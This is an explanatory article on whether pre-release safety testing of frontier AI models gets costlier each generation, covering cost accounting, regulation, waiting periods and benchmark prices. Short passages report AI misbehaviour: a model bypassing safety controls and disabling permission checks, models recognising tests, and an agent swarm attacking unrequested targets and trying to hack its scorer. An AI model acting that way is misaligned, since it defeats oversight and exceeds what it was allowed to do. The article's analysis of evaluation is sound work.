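# Will safety evaluation of frontier AI models grow costlier with each generation?

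## What safety evaluation before release involves and how its cost is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, or using it widely inside the company, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving users. This testing, usually called pre-deployment evaluation, takes computing time, expert labour and calendar time. Developers repeat much of it for each generation, meaning each new flagship model that is clearly more capable than the last. Whether the cost per model will keep rising is an empirical question that remains partly open. Drug development is a discouraging precedent, since the cost of developing a new medicine rose for about sixty years.

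Developers largely decide for themselves what to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger safeguards. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some policies also cover mass persuasion or models that copy themselves onto other servers. Much of the work before a release goes into checking whether the new model has crossed one of these thresholds. Seven companies commit to drawing out a model's full ability during tests, because a badly prompted model can look safer than it is.

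### How developers and outsiders test a model

A system card is a developer's report on testing, published alongside a model. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which was published on 1 September 2026 and runs to more than 200 pages. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards than Mythos. Anthropic has since replaced both (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

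The simplest tests are question sets. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions, many of which depend on an image. Experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Another set contains harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the score is the share of answers that give no help with the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without its product instructions. Once a question set exists, a developer can run it on the next model with little human work. But a model that answers virology questions well may still be unable to complete a virology project.

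Agent evaluations address that gap by having the model work through a task in many steps, with tools, instead of answering one question. The emphasis on them is fairly recent. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In ExploitBench, one of the cybersecurity tests in the Mythos report, the model receives a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has to build a working attack. The model gets five attempts at each of 41 flaws in each of two modes, one uninterrupted and one in which the software prompts it to continue if it gives up early. That makes 410 runs of up to 300 turns each. Mythos 5.1 achieved a complete exploit in 222 of them.

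Some agent evaluations in biology take far longer per attempt. In one, the model predicts which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a virus shell will assemble correctly. Anthropic ran eight attempts under each of five conditions and gave each attempt up to 24 hours of tool use with an advanced chip. If every attempt used the full 24 hours, testing one model would take a total of 960 hours.

Automatic grading works when success is easy to check. For open-ended dangers, developers use red teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful output or behaviour from a model. Specialists in biology and chemistry worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable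 expert, while a third gave it 0. Because experts can disagree this widely, a developer can't rely much on one opinion and has to pay for several.

Uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. In the simplest design, novices attempt a task with the model, others attempt it without, and graders compare the results. Anthropic also used a variant with a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included plant-disease specialists, and graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but their guesses are weaker evidence than a comparison group would give. A larger exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November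 had 16 participants in each of two scenarios, according to passages from the model's system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days.

Developers do not do all of this for every release. Anthropic may skip uplift trials and other laborious tests for models that do not push the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment. Labor costs are therefore highest for flagship models.

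Tests for unsafe behaviour measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran automated audits of the model in simulated situations and monitored its own staff's use of it. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety controls or started helper programs with permission checks disabled. Behaviour that rare would be hard to find in a small test. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and evaluators then have to work out how it would act outside a test.

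Anthropic ran most of these evaluations in-house, but outside groups took part. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent roughly 74 hours trying to defeat Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, using more than 6,500 requests. OpenAI uses outsiders to review its testing methods as well as to test its models.

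*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers' access to a model before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Two outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had less than a week. More time lets testers design tests for the particular model and repeat the ones that went wrong, but it also requires more work from the developer's staff and can conflict with the release date. As of July 2026, such testing still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios. UK AISI has said the science is too young for outside evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

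### The cost of evaluating one model

Four kinds of expense make up the bill:

**cost per model = F/N + R + H + D**

F is the cost of building a test set. It covers writing the tasks and the grading software, and paying for human baselines, which are experts' timed attempts at the same tasks. One biology test in the Mythos report uses results from 57 people, each told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. N is the number of models the test set serves before saturation, when models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them or puts an upper limit on their ability. F divided by N is the building cost per model. If several developers share a test, N counts all of their models, so the cost per model falls.

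Anthropic dropped CyberGym, an older cybersecurity test, from the Mythos report because it was saturated. It also stopped running a set of automated tests of AI research skill after recent models passed the highest human scores on many of them. Tests still in use also need upkeep. When Anthropic tightened the isolation of the environment for one test of its safeguards, two tasks broke. It removed them, added seven new ones and reran the whole test on four models.

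R is the computing cost of the runs. It depends on how many attempts the test needs, how long each lasts and the model's price per token (a fragment of text, roughly a short word). At Fable 5.2's list price, a run that produced two million tokens of output would cost $80. H is the cost of expert work on the particular model, such as red teaming, uplift studies and reading transcripts to interpret scores. The 57 people above belong under F because their results apply to every later model, whereas a red teamer's findings on Mythos 5.1 apply only to that model.

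D, the cost of delay, is the hardest to estimate. It includes only the delay that evaluation adds. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, and work finished before the model is ready does not delay its release. D also depends on whose losses are counted. While a finished model sits unreleased, the developer loses revenue and would-be users lose the benefit of using it. The developer's loss alone is easier to estimate and may be much smaller than the combined loss.

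In an example with invented numbers, a test set costs $2 million to build and serves four models, or $0.5 million per model. For each model, the runs cost $0.2 million and the experts $0.3 million. Evaluation delays the release by ten days, and the developer loses $0.1 million in revenue each day, or $1 million in all. The total cost per model is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.0 = $2 million. The next generation needs a harder test set, which costs $4 million and saturates after two models, but the developer has learned to do more of the work during training, so the delay shrinks to five days.

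| Invented figures | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| F/N, share of building the tests | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
| R, computing cost of the runs | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| H, expert work | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |
| D, cost of delay | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
| **Cost per model** | **$2.0 million** | **$3.5 million** |
| Cost of running the old test set | $0.2 million | $0.02 million |
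| Training cost | $100 million | $350 million |
| Evaluation as a share of training cost | 2% | 1% |
| Delay to release | 10 days | 5 days |

Measured in dollars per model, evaluation has become 75% costlier. Two-thirds of the increase in F/N comes from the shorter life of the test set. If it had lasted for four models, as its predecessor did, the later total would have been $2.5 million.

Evaluation has become ten times cheaper when measured in dollars for a fixed test, since the same questions now cost $20,000 to run. A similar saving occurs in practice. Anthropic reported that its new model matched or beat Fable 5 on coding tasks with tools at roughly half the cost per task. The saving is worth less than it seems if the old test has saturated, because its result is then weak evidence of how dangerous the new model is.

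Evaluation cost has halved as a share of training cost. This share is the relevant measure of whether a developer can afford the work, and it can keep falling as long as training budgets grow faster than evaluation budgets. It is less informative about an outside tester, whose income may not grow with the developer's. The evaluation period has also halved, from ten days to five. That could mean that the work was better organised or that the testers had too little time, and we can't tell which from the number alone. So people who disagree about whether evaluation is getting more expensive or cheaper may both be right about the same model, because they are using different measures.

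### Drug approval and its two kinds of error

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals. In Phase 1 trials, it gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find safe doses. In Phase 2, it checks for benefits and side effects in up to several hundred patients. In Phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. FDA staff review the results before the agency decides whether to approve the drug.

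The rules grew out of two disasters. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibiotic in toxic diethylene glycol, and 105 people died, as *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* recounts. A 1938 act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sleeping pill, caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. According to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*, news reports about Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had kept thalidomide off the American market, built support for stronger regulation.

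Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, Senator Estes Kefauver's original bill aimed partly to lower drug prices and lacked support in the Senate, and most of its measures on price competition had been removed by the time it passed. The law required proof of efficacy as well as safety, and explicit FDA approval before marketing (*Need for NAMs*). The standard for efficacy was "substantial evidence", a phrase that *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) traces to the thalidomide case. There is dispute over how much the law added to the cost of new drugs and whether it prevented more deaths than it caused.

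An agency with this power can be too cautious, delaying or blocking a product whose benefits outweigh its harms, as when patients die waiting for a drug that works. It can also be too lax, letting a product onto the market whose harms outweigh its benefits, as happened with thalidomide in Europe. According to *Orphans in the Market*, the FDA weighed these two risks after 1962 and emphasized evaluation before marketing.

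Faulty tests can lead to the same two errors with AI models. Charnock and colleagues distinguish false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous ability, from false positives, in which they overestimate one. A false negative can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back, and a false positive can lead it to hold back one that was fit for release. They think giving testers more time and deeper access should reduce both. But the extra time can postpone the release, and if the model was sound all along, the delay hurts its users.

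## The view that safety requirements accumulate

One political reason to expect rising costs is that governments and companies add safety requirements after accidents and seldom remove them. Each generation of models may therefore have to meet all the old requirements and a few new ones. The best-known version of this argument is about medicines. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) lists a "cautious regulator" as one of four main causes of Eroom's law, the finding that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. The paper compares drug regulation to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn in only one direction.

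### How the ratchet works

An accident prompts a new requirement, as the poisonings of 1937 and the thalidomide births did. The requirement can then remain in force after it stops being useful. Scannell and colleagues suspected this of the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a chemical causes mutations. They thought it probably added little to drug safety but still eliminated some promising compounds.

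Officials have little reason to drop such a test, because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. Reporters can find and name the people killed by an approved drug. When a drug that works is delayed, the people who die in the meantime seem to have died of their disease, and usually nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved.

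A hypothetical drug approval shows how this distorts a decision. A new drug has a 5% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 1,000 people, and another year of trials would certainly reveal it. Without the drug, 200 people whom it could have saved will die during that year. Approving now would lead to 50 deaths on average and waiting would lead to 200, so the agency should approve. But if the public blames officials for every death from the drug and for only one in ten of the deaths from delay, officials can expect blame for 50 deaths if they approve and 20 if they wait, so waiting looks better to them. The same bias protects old requirements, because an official who scraps one gets little credit for the savings and most of the blame for any accident that follows.

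A rule costs an established drug company money, but it also protects the company from new competitors, which have yet to hire the staff and build the systems that the rule requires. The established company has already done both, so it has less reason to press for repeal.

Regulators then add paperwork because they distrust the companies. A drug company runs the trials of its own product, so the regulator demands records that would make cheating hard to hide. When one company is caught cheating, the regulator requires extra documentation from all of them, including the honest ones.

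A ratchet explains why costs rise, but the added safety may still be worth the money. Scannell and colleagues conceded that society may be right to prefer a tougher regulator. People who already have decent treatments can reasonably ask for more proof before they try a new one.

### New duties for AI developers

Some of these steps are recognisable in AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that one of his two reasons was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was scoring them. Amodei also acknowledged that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages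 and that the company still chooses what goes into them. He proposed bringing in outside evaluators. In this case, extensive documentation did not settle the problem of trust, and the proposed solution was to add more checking.

The table lists the main duties that American developers have taken on or will soon face. Its last column uses terms from the previous section's cost identity, where H is expert work on a model and D is the cost of delay.

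| Date | Measure | Main duties | Term it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents | H |
| November 2026 (announced) | OpenAI's internal rules | Write safety cases, pass a review at each stage before release | H and D |
| 31 December 2026 | White House accord (voluntary) | Set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor | H |
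| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | H |
| January 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | H |
| January 2028 | Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an annual outside audit | H |

California's law is the model for the other two states. According to a legislative analysis, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), it requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a report on it. It must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. Breaking these rules or its own framework can cost the developer up to $1 million per violation.

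The official cost estimates for the law cover the state's expenses but not what developers would pay. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. That estimate first appeared in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), which analysed an earlier text under which the department would have received the incident reports. The final law gives that job to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's sponsors argued that it requires little beyond what companies already do voluntarily. They had an interest in saying so, but developers were already publishing safety policies and system cards.

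SB 53 does not dictate which tests a developer must run or how many, so it adds little directly to R, the computing cost of the runs. Its main burden is the expert time spent writing and checking documents. Some of this work recurs every year or quarter, regardless of how many models the developer releases. If a developer spent a hypothetical $3 million a year on this recurring work, each model's share would be $1 million with three releases a year and $0.5 million with six. Requirements can therefore accumulate while the cost per model stays flat, if the developer releases models more often.

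New York and Illinois added less than the length of the list suggests. All three states use the same basic template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so a developer that complies in California can reuse much of the work. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which is shorter than California's deadline, so a company operating in both states has to be ready to meet it.

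The largest addition is the Illinois audit. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, will be the first US law to require annual compliance audits of large frontier developers by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move away from relying on developers' own reports, which matches the distrust step of the ratchet almost exactly. But the auditor checks whether a company has complied, which could take much less work than retesting its models.

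Audit requirements failed twice in California before Illinois adopted one. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required outside audits and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The July 2025 text of California's SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, but the final law's list of duties omits them, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois then required audits from 2028, two years earlier than California had considered. A developer that operates nationally has to comply with the strictest state, so a requirement adopted by one state is enough to bind it.

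At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline. How much the auditors add to H will depend heavily on those standards and on whether one audit can satisfy both the federal government and Illinois.

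OpenAI's own rules affect release dates more directly. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company announced a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. It also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Writing one takes expert work, and waiting for a review delays the model. OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This is better evidence of added cost than a list of legal duties, though it doesn't show how much of the time went into evaluation and how much into fixing the problems found.

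In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how safety requirements can spread without an accident or a regulator. He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. Legislators can then make a common practice mandatory, as California did with published safety frameworks, after which a company can no longer drop it to save money.

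Other parts of the drug argument fit AI less well. California's law applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Smaller companies that cross only the computing threshold publish a more limited report. These thresholds give an established company little protection against newcomers. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups also opposed the bill rather than tolerating it.

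The asymmetry of blame is also weaker for now, because the person who decides when to release a model usually works for the developer. Delay immediately loses the company revenue and ground to competitors, so its bias may well be towards releasing too early. That would change if an official made the decision. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Amodei also wants the government to have this power, along with mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license. Mandatory testing could raise every term of the identity, whereas the laws passed so far mostly raise H.

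### Proposed waiting periods

Of the proposals, fixed waiting periods would add the most to D. Amodei suggests that a significantly more capable model should not help to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, so that AI systems don't build their own successors faster than people can follow. The passage, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would let an agency increase the period "substantially" but does not mention shortening it. In the meantime, Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

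Anna Wang proposes another version in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a minimum number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version of the model internally only for safety testing, though the auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. Wang would start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together. If the wait grew for this reason, evaluation would become slower with each generation even without another accident.

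The losses from these waits would depend on what they block. Amodei's rule restricts a model's use in AI research but lets the company sell it from the first day, so customers would lose nothing immediately and D would consist of slower research. Wang's rule covers nearly all internal use, so staff would also have to do their ordinary work with an older model. Under either rule, some of the wait would overlap with tests the developer would run anyway.

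Forecasters have estimated how much a waiting period would slow AI development as a whole. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to one model after another, but it stays fairly small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimated, with wide uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

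Many who responded to Amodei's essay wanted longer waits. Lifland recommended a period longer than 90 days. Häggström called the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Wang cites an idea from the AI Futures Project under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could assist AI research. These writers already wanted AI development to slow down or stop, so their views are a poor guide to what Congress would pass. But if a waiting period did become law, they would argue for extending it, and each new incident would help their case.

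### Rules that governments and companies have loosened

AI safety requirements can be withdrawn, as has happened in the United States. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In a later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration.

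That later order, signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials therefore cannot use that section as a basis for licensing, but Congress could still create a licensing system by law. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft the White House had postponed in May was nearly identical. The order was therefore not a retreat from a stricter plan.

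In practice, the administration has also intervened in releases. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, it used export controls to delay the release of Claude Fable, and by the end of September it had negotiated the accord. Federal policy therefore loosened in 2025 and tightened again in 2026. Policy that reverses this quickly is not a ratchet, and a developer planning its testing budget can't count on either further tightening or renewed loosening.

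State rules could disappear in a similar way. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block models would also override state AI laws. If it passed in that form, developers might face one federal hurdle instead of several sets of state paperwork, which could lower H and raise D. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. That would let requirements accumulate at both levels.

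California has its own modest safeguard. From 2027 a state department must review each year whether the definitions in SB 53 still suit the technology and recommend changes. The review could lead to a narrower law or a wider one, though the current pressure is mostly to widen it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that governments that act too early risk entrenching ineffective policies, but they also say that SB 53 should not be the last word and that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The oldest of the state laws has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether legislators will remove duties that prove useless.

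Companies can change their own policies much faster. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. The April 2025 version removed it, which meant one fewer set of tests to build and run. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so companies can evidently copy each other's laxity as well as their precautions. California's law may encourage developers to make vaguer promises, because they can now be fined for breaking the ones they publish.

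Anthropic has loosened its *Responsible Scaling Policy* too. In October 2024 it raised the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and committed instead to publishing regular risk reports. The old pledge might have delayed a model for months, whereas the reports take expert time even when nothing is wrong.

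## The view that more capable models cost more to test

Testing could become more expensive even if no government or company added another requirement. A more capable model can finish longer and harder tasks, so testers need longer and harder tasks to find its limits. Those tasks take more work to write, more computing to run and often more expert time to grade, which would raise F, R and H respectively in the cost identity. N, the number of models that share a test set, would fall.

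### What tests have cost so far

In 2022 researchers at Stanford University released HELM, a collection of question sets covering 42 scenarios. Running it on a commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926, depending on the model, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face that collects published test prices. The other tests in the table evaluate agents, which are models combined with software that gives them tools and keeps them working.

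| Test | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One model, question sets in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| GAIA | One agent, general tasks that need tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | One agent, one attempt at each of 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, one attempt to replicate each of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine tests, 21,730 runs | about $40,000 |

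These prices do not rise steadily. Running HELM on the most expensive model of 2022 cost more than running PaperBench on one agent does, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard averages only about $4,400 per model for all nine tests. The large differences are in the cost of a single attempt. An average run on the leaderboard cost $1.84, whereas each PaperBench paper costs about $475. Most of that pays for the agent's output, and about $66 pays for a second model that grades the work. Agent evaluations have therefore not all become more expensive, but testers who move from short tasks to long ones pay far more per task.

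Some of the spending is avoidable. On GAIA, one agent built on OpenAI's o3 model cost $2,828 and solved 28.5% of the tasks, while another agent solved 57.6% for $1,686. A separate study found a 33-fold spread in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks. But someone testing for dangerous abilities can't just pick the cheapest set-up, because a poor one can make the model look less capable than it is. The tester has to pay to try several.

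Most of these prices also cover only one attempt per task, and a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight of eight attempts. An agent that scores 60% on a single run could be solving the same 60% of tasks every time, which would keep its stricter score at 60%. It could also have a 60% chance on every task, which would lower its stricter score to 1.7% (0.6⁸). A tester has to repeat the tasks to find out which is closer to the truth.

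Repeating an evaluation is expensive because each repeat is a complete new run. Eight runs of everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cost about $320,000 instead of $40,000, and eight runs of PaperBench would cost about $76,000 for one agent. Averaging eight runs costs eight times as much as a single run but reduces the random variation in the result by a factor of only about 2.8, the square root of eight.

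Testers often can't afford to run a whole test repeatedly. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe eight months of maintaining a public collection of more than 70 tests. They warn against trusting single runs, yet when their contributors check that a new test works, they often run only 10–20% of it, or as much as $100 will buy. For question sets, they suggest stopping once the variation from rerunning a question is small compared with the variation between questions, because further repeats are then of little use.

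All these sums are small for a developer that spends $50 million or more on training a model, but they are a serious obstacle for universities and small nonprofits. The measured computing prices are therefore better evidence that outsiders will struggle to check frontier models than that developers will.

### Why money collects at the edge of a model's ability

The most detailed recent cost figures come from a test of mathematics rather than safety. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 341 theorems to prove in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Each model could spend up to $200 per theorem. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606 at the models' public prices, or about $41 per run and $14,000 per model.

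Failed runs made up 45% of all runs but 61.8% of the spending, and cost $57 on average, twice as much as successful ones. A model can stop once it finds a proof, but otherwise it keeps trying until it gives up or runs out of budget. The testing software also normally instructed a model to keep working if it gave up before spending a tenth of its budget.

Spending was also concentrated on the hardest theorems. All the models failed to prove the same 59, and only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved another 66. Those 125 theorems made up 37% of the test and accounted for 52.3% of the spending.

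Dropping the expensive theorems would have halved the bill, but it would also have hidden nearly all of the gap between the two best models. On the full test, Astra proved 281 theorems and the runner-up, Claude Opus 5, proved 211. On the 216 theorems that would have remained, Astra proved 215 and Opus 5 still proved 211. Testers therefore can't drop the tasks that a frontier model finds difficult to save money without losing much of the evidence that separates the best models, and they will need new difficult tasks for each generation as models learn to solve the old ones.

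The $200 limit was a choice, and Arnal and colleagues point out that a smaller budget would still produce a fair ranking. But a safety test needs more than a ranking. If a criminal group would spend $2,000 on an attack, a test that stops at $50 could miss an ability the group would find.

AutoformBench also provides evidence against running everything eight times. Arnal and colleagues had two of the models attempt 72 of the theorems three times each. Each model got the same result all three times on 69 of the 72. This may be because an agent writing a proof can check it with the Lean software before submitting it, while an agent dealing with a customer has no such check. How many repeats a test needs, and therefore much of its price, depends on the kind of task.

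### Time horizons and the price of human experts

METR, the evaluation nonprofit, uses a measure with no built-in maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR pays experts to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

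**P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

where P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

To find h, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Suppose the longest tasks in the suite take four hours, and there are 20 of them. A model with a 40-hour horizon would solve 18.2 of them on average, and a model with an 80-hour horizon would solve 19.0. Doubling the horizon would therefore add less than one solved task on average. On METR's scale, saturation makes the estimate of h extremely uncertain instead of bunching scores at a maximum.

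In January METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take an expert eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. At first this helped, lowering the upper end of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central figure to 2.3 times.

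Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few days later. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to roughly eight or 20. METR's analysis methods also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for the winter called the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and on 8 May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

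The enlarged suite had lasted 14 weeks. In that time METR used it to publish results for eight more models from several companies, which spread the cost, so the money was not wasted. But a suite that covers every model except the newest and strongest is of limited use for deciding whether to release that model.

Longer tasks are expensive mainly because people must be paid to attempt them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, according to Lee, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced people, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part. Human attempts also cost more than computing in RE-Bench, an older METR test with seven research tasks. One pass through it takes $140 to $840 of computing. The 71 expert attempts used for comparison lasted up to eight hours each, so at $50 an hour they would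 cost up to $28,400.

METR estimated in January that horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Suppose METR wanted one human attempt at each of 30 tasks that match the newest model's horizon. If that horizon were 40 hours, the attempts would cost $60,000 at the minimum rate. After three more doublings, which would take about 13 months, the tasks would be 320 hours long and the attempts would cost $480,000. Each attempt would also take eight working weeks, during which the horizon would go through nearly half of another doubling.

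METR has avoided much of this expense by estimating how long tasks take people instead of measuring it. It had human results for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite, which makes its time horizons less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two experts, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Estimates may therefore be good enough for tracking how fast AI is improving, but not for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

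Testing models to a higher standard of reliability would cost even more. A METR researcher who helped write the original study said that building tasks and timing humans were "super expensive", and that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. For 40-hour tasks, one human attempt at each would cost at least $600,000. The share of faulty tasks would have to be below one in a hundred, because otherwise even a perfect model would appear to fall short of 99%.

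Testing a new model takes considerable labour even when the task suite is finished. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first learn how the model behaves, choose the software around it and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times, for about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious results. METR says it lacks the capacity to cover every notable model. After its May update, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among those without a published horizon.

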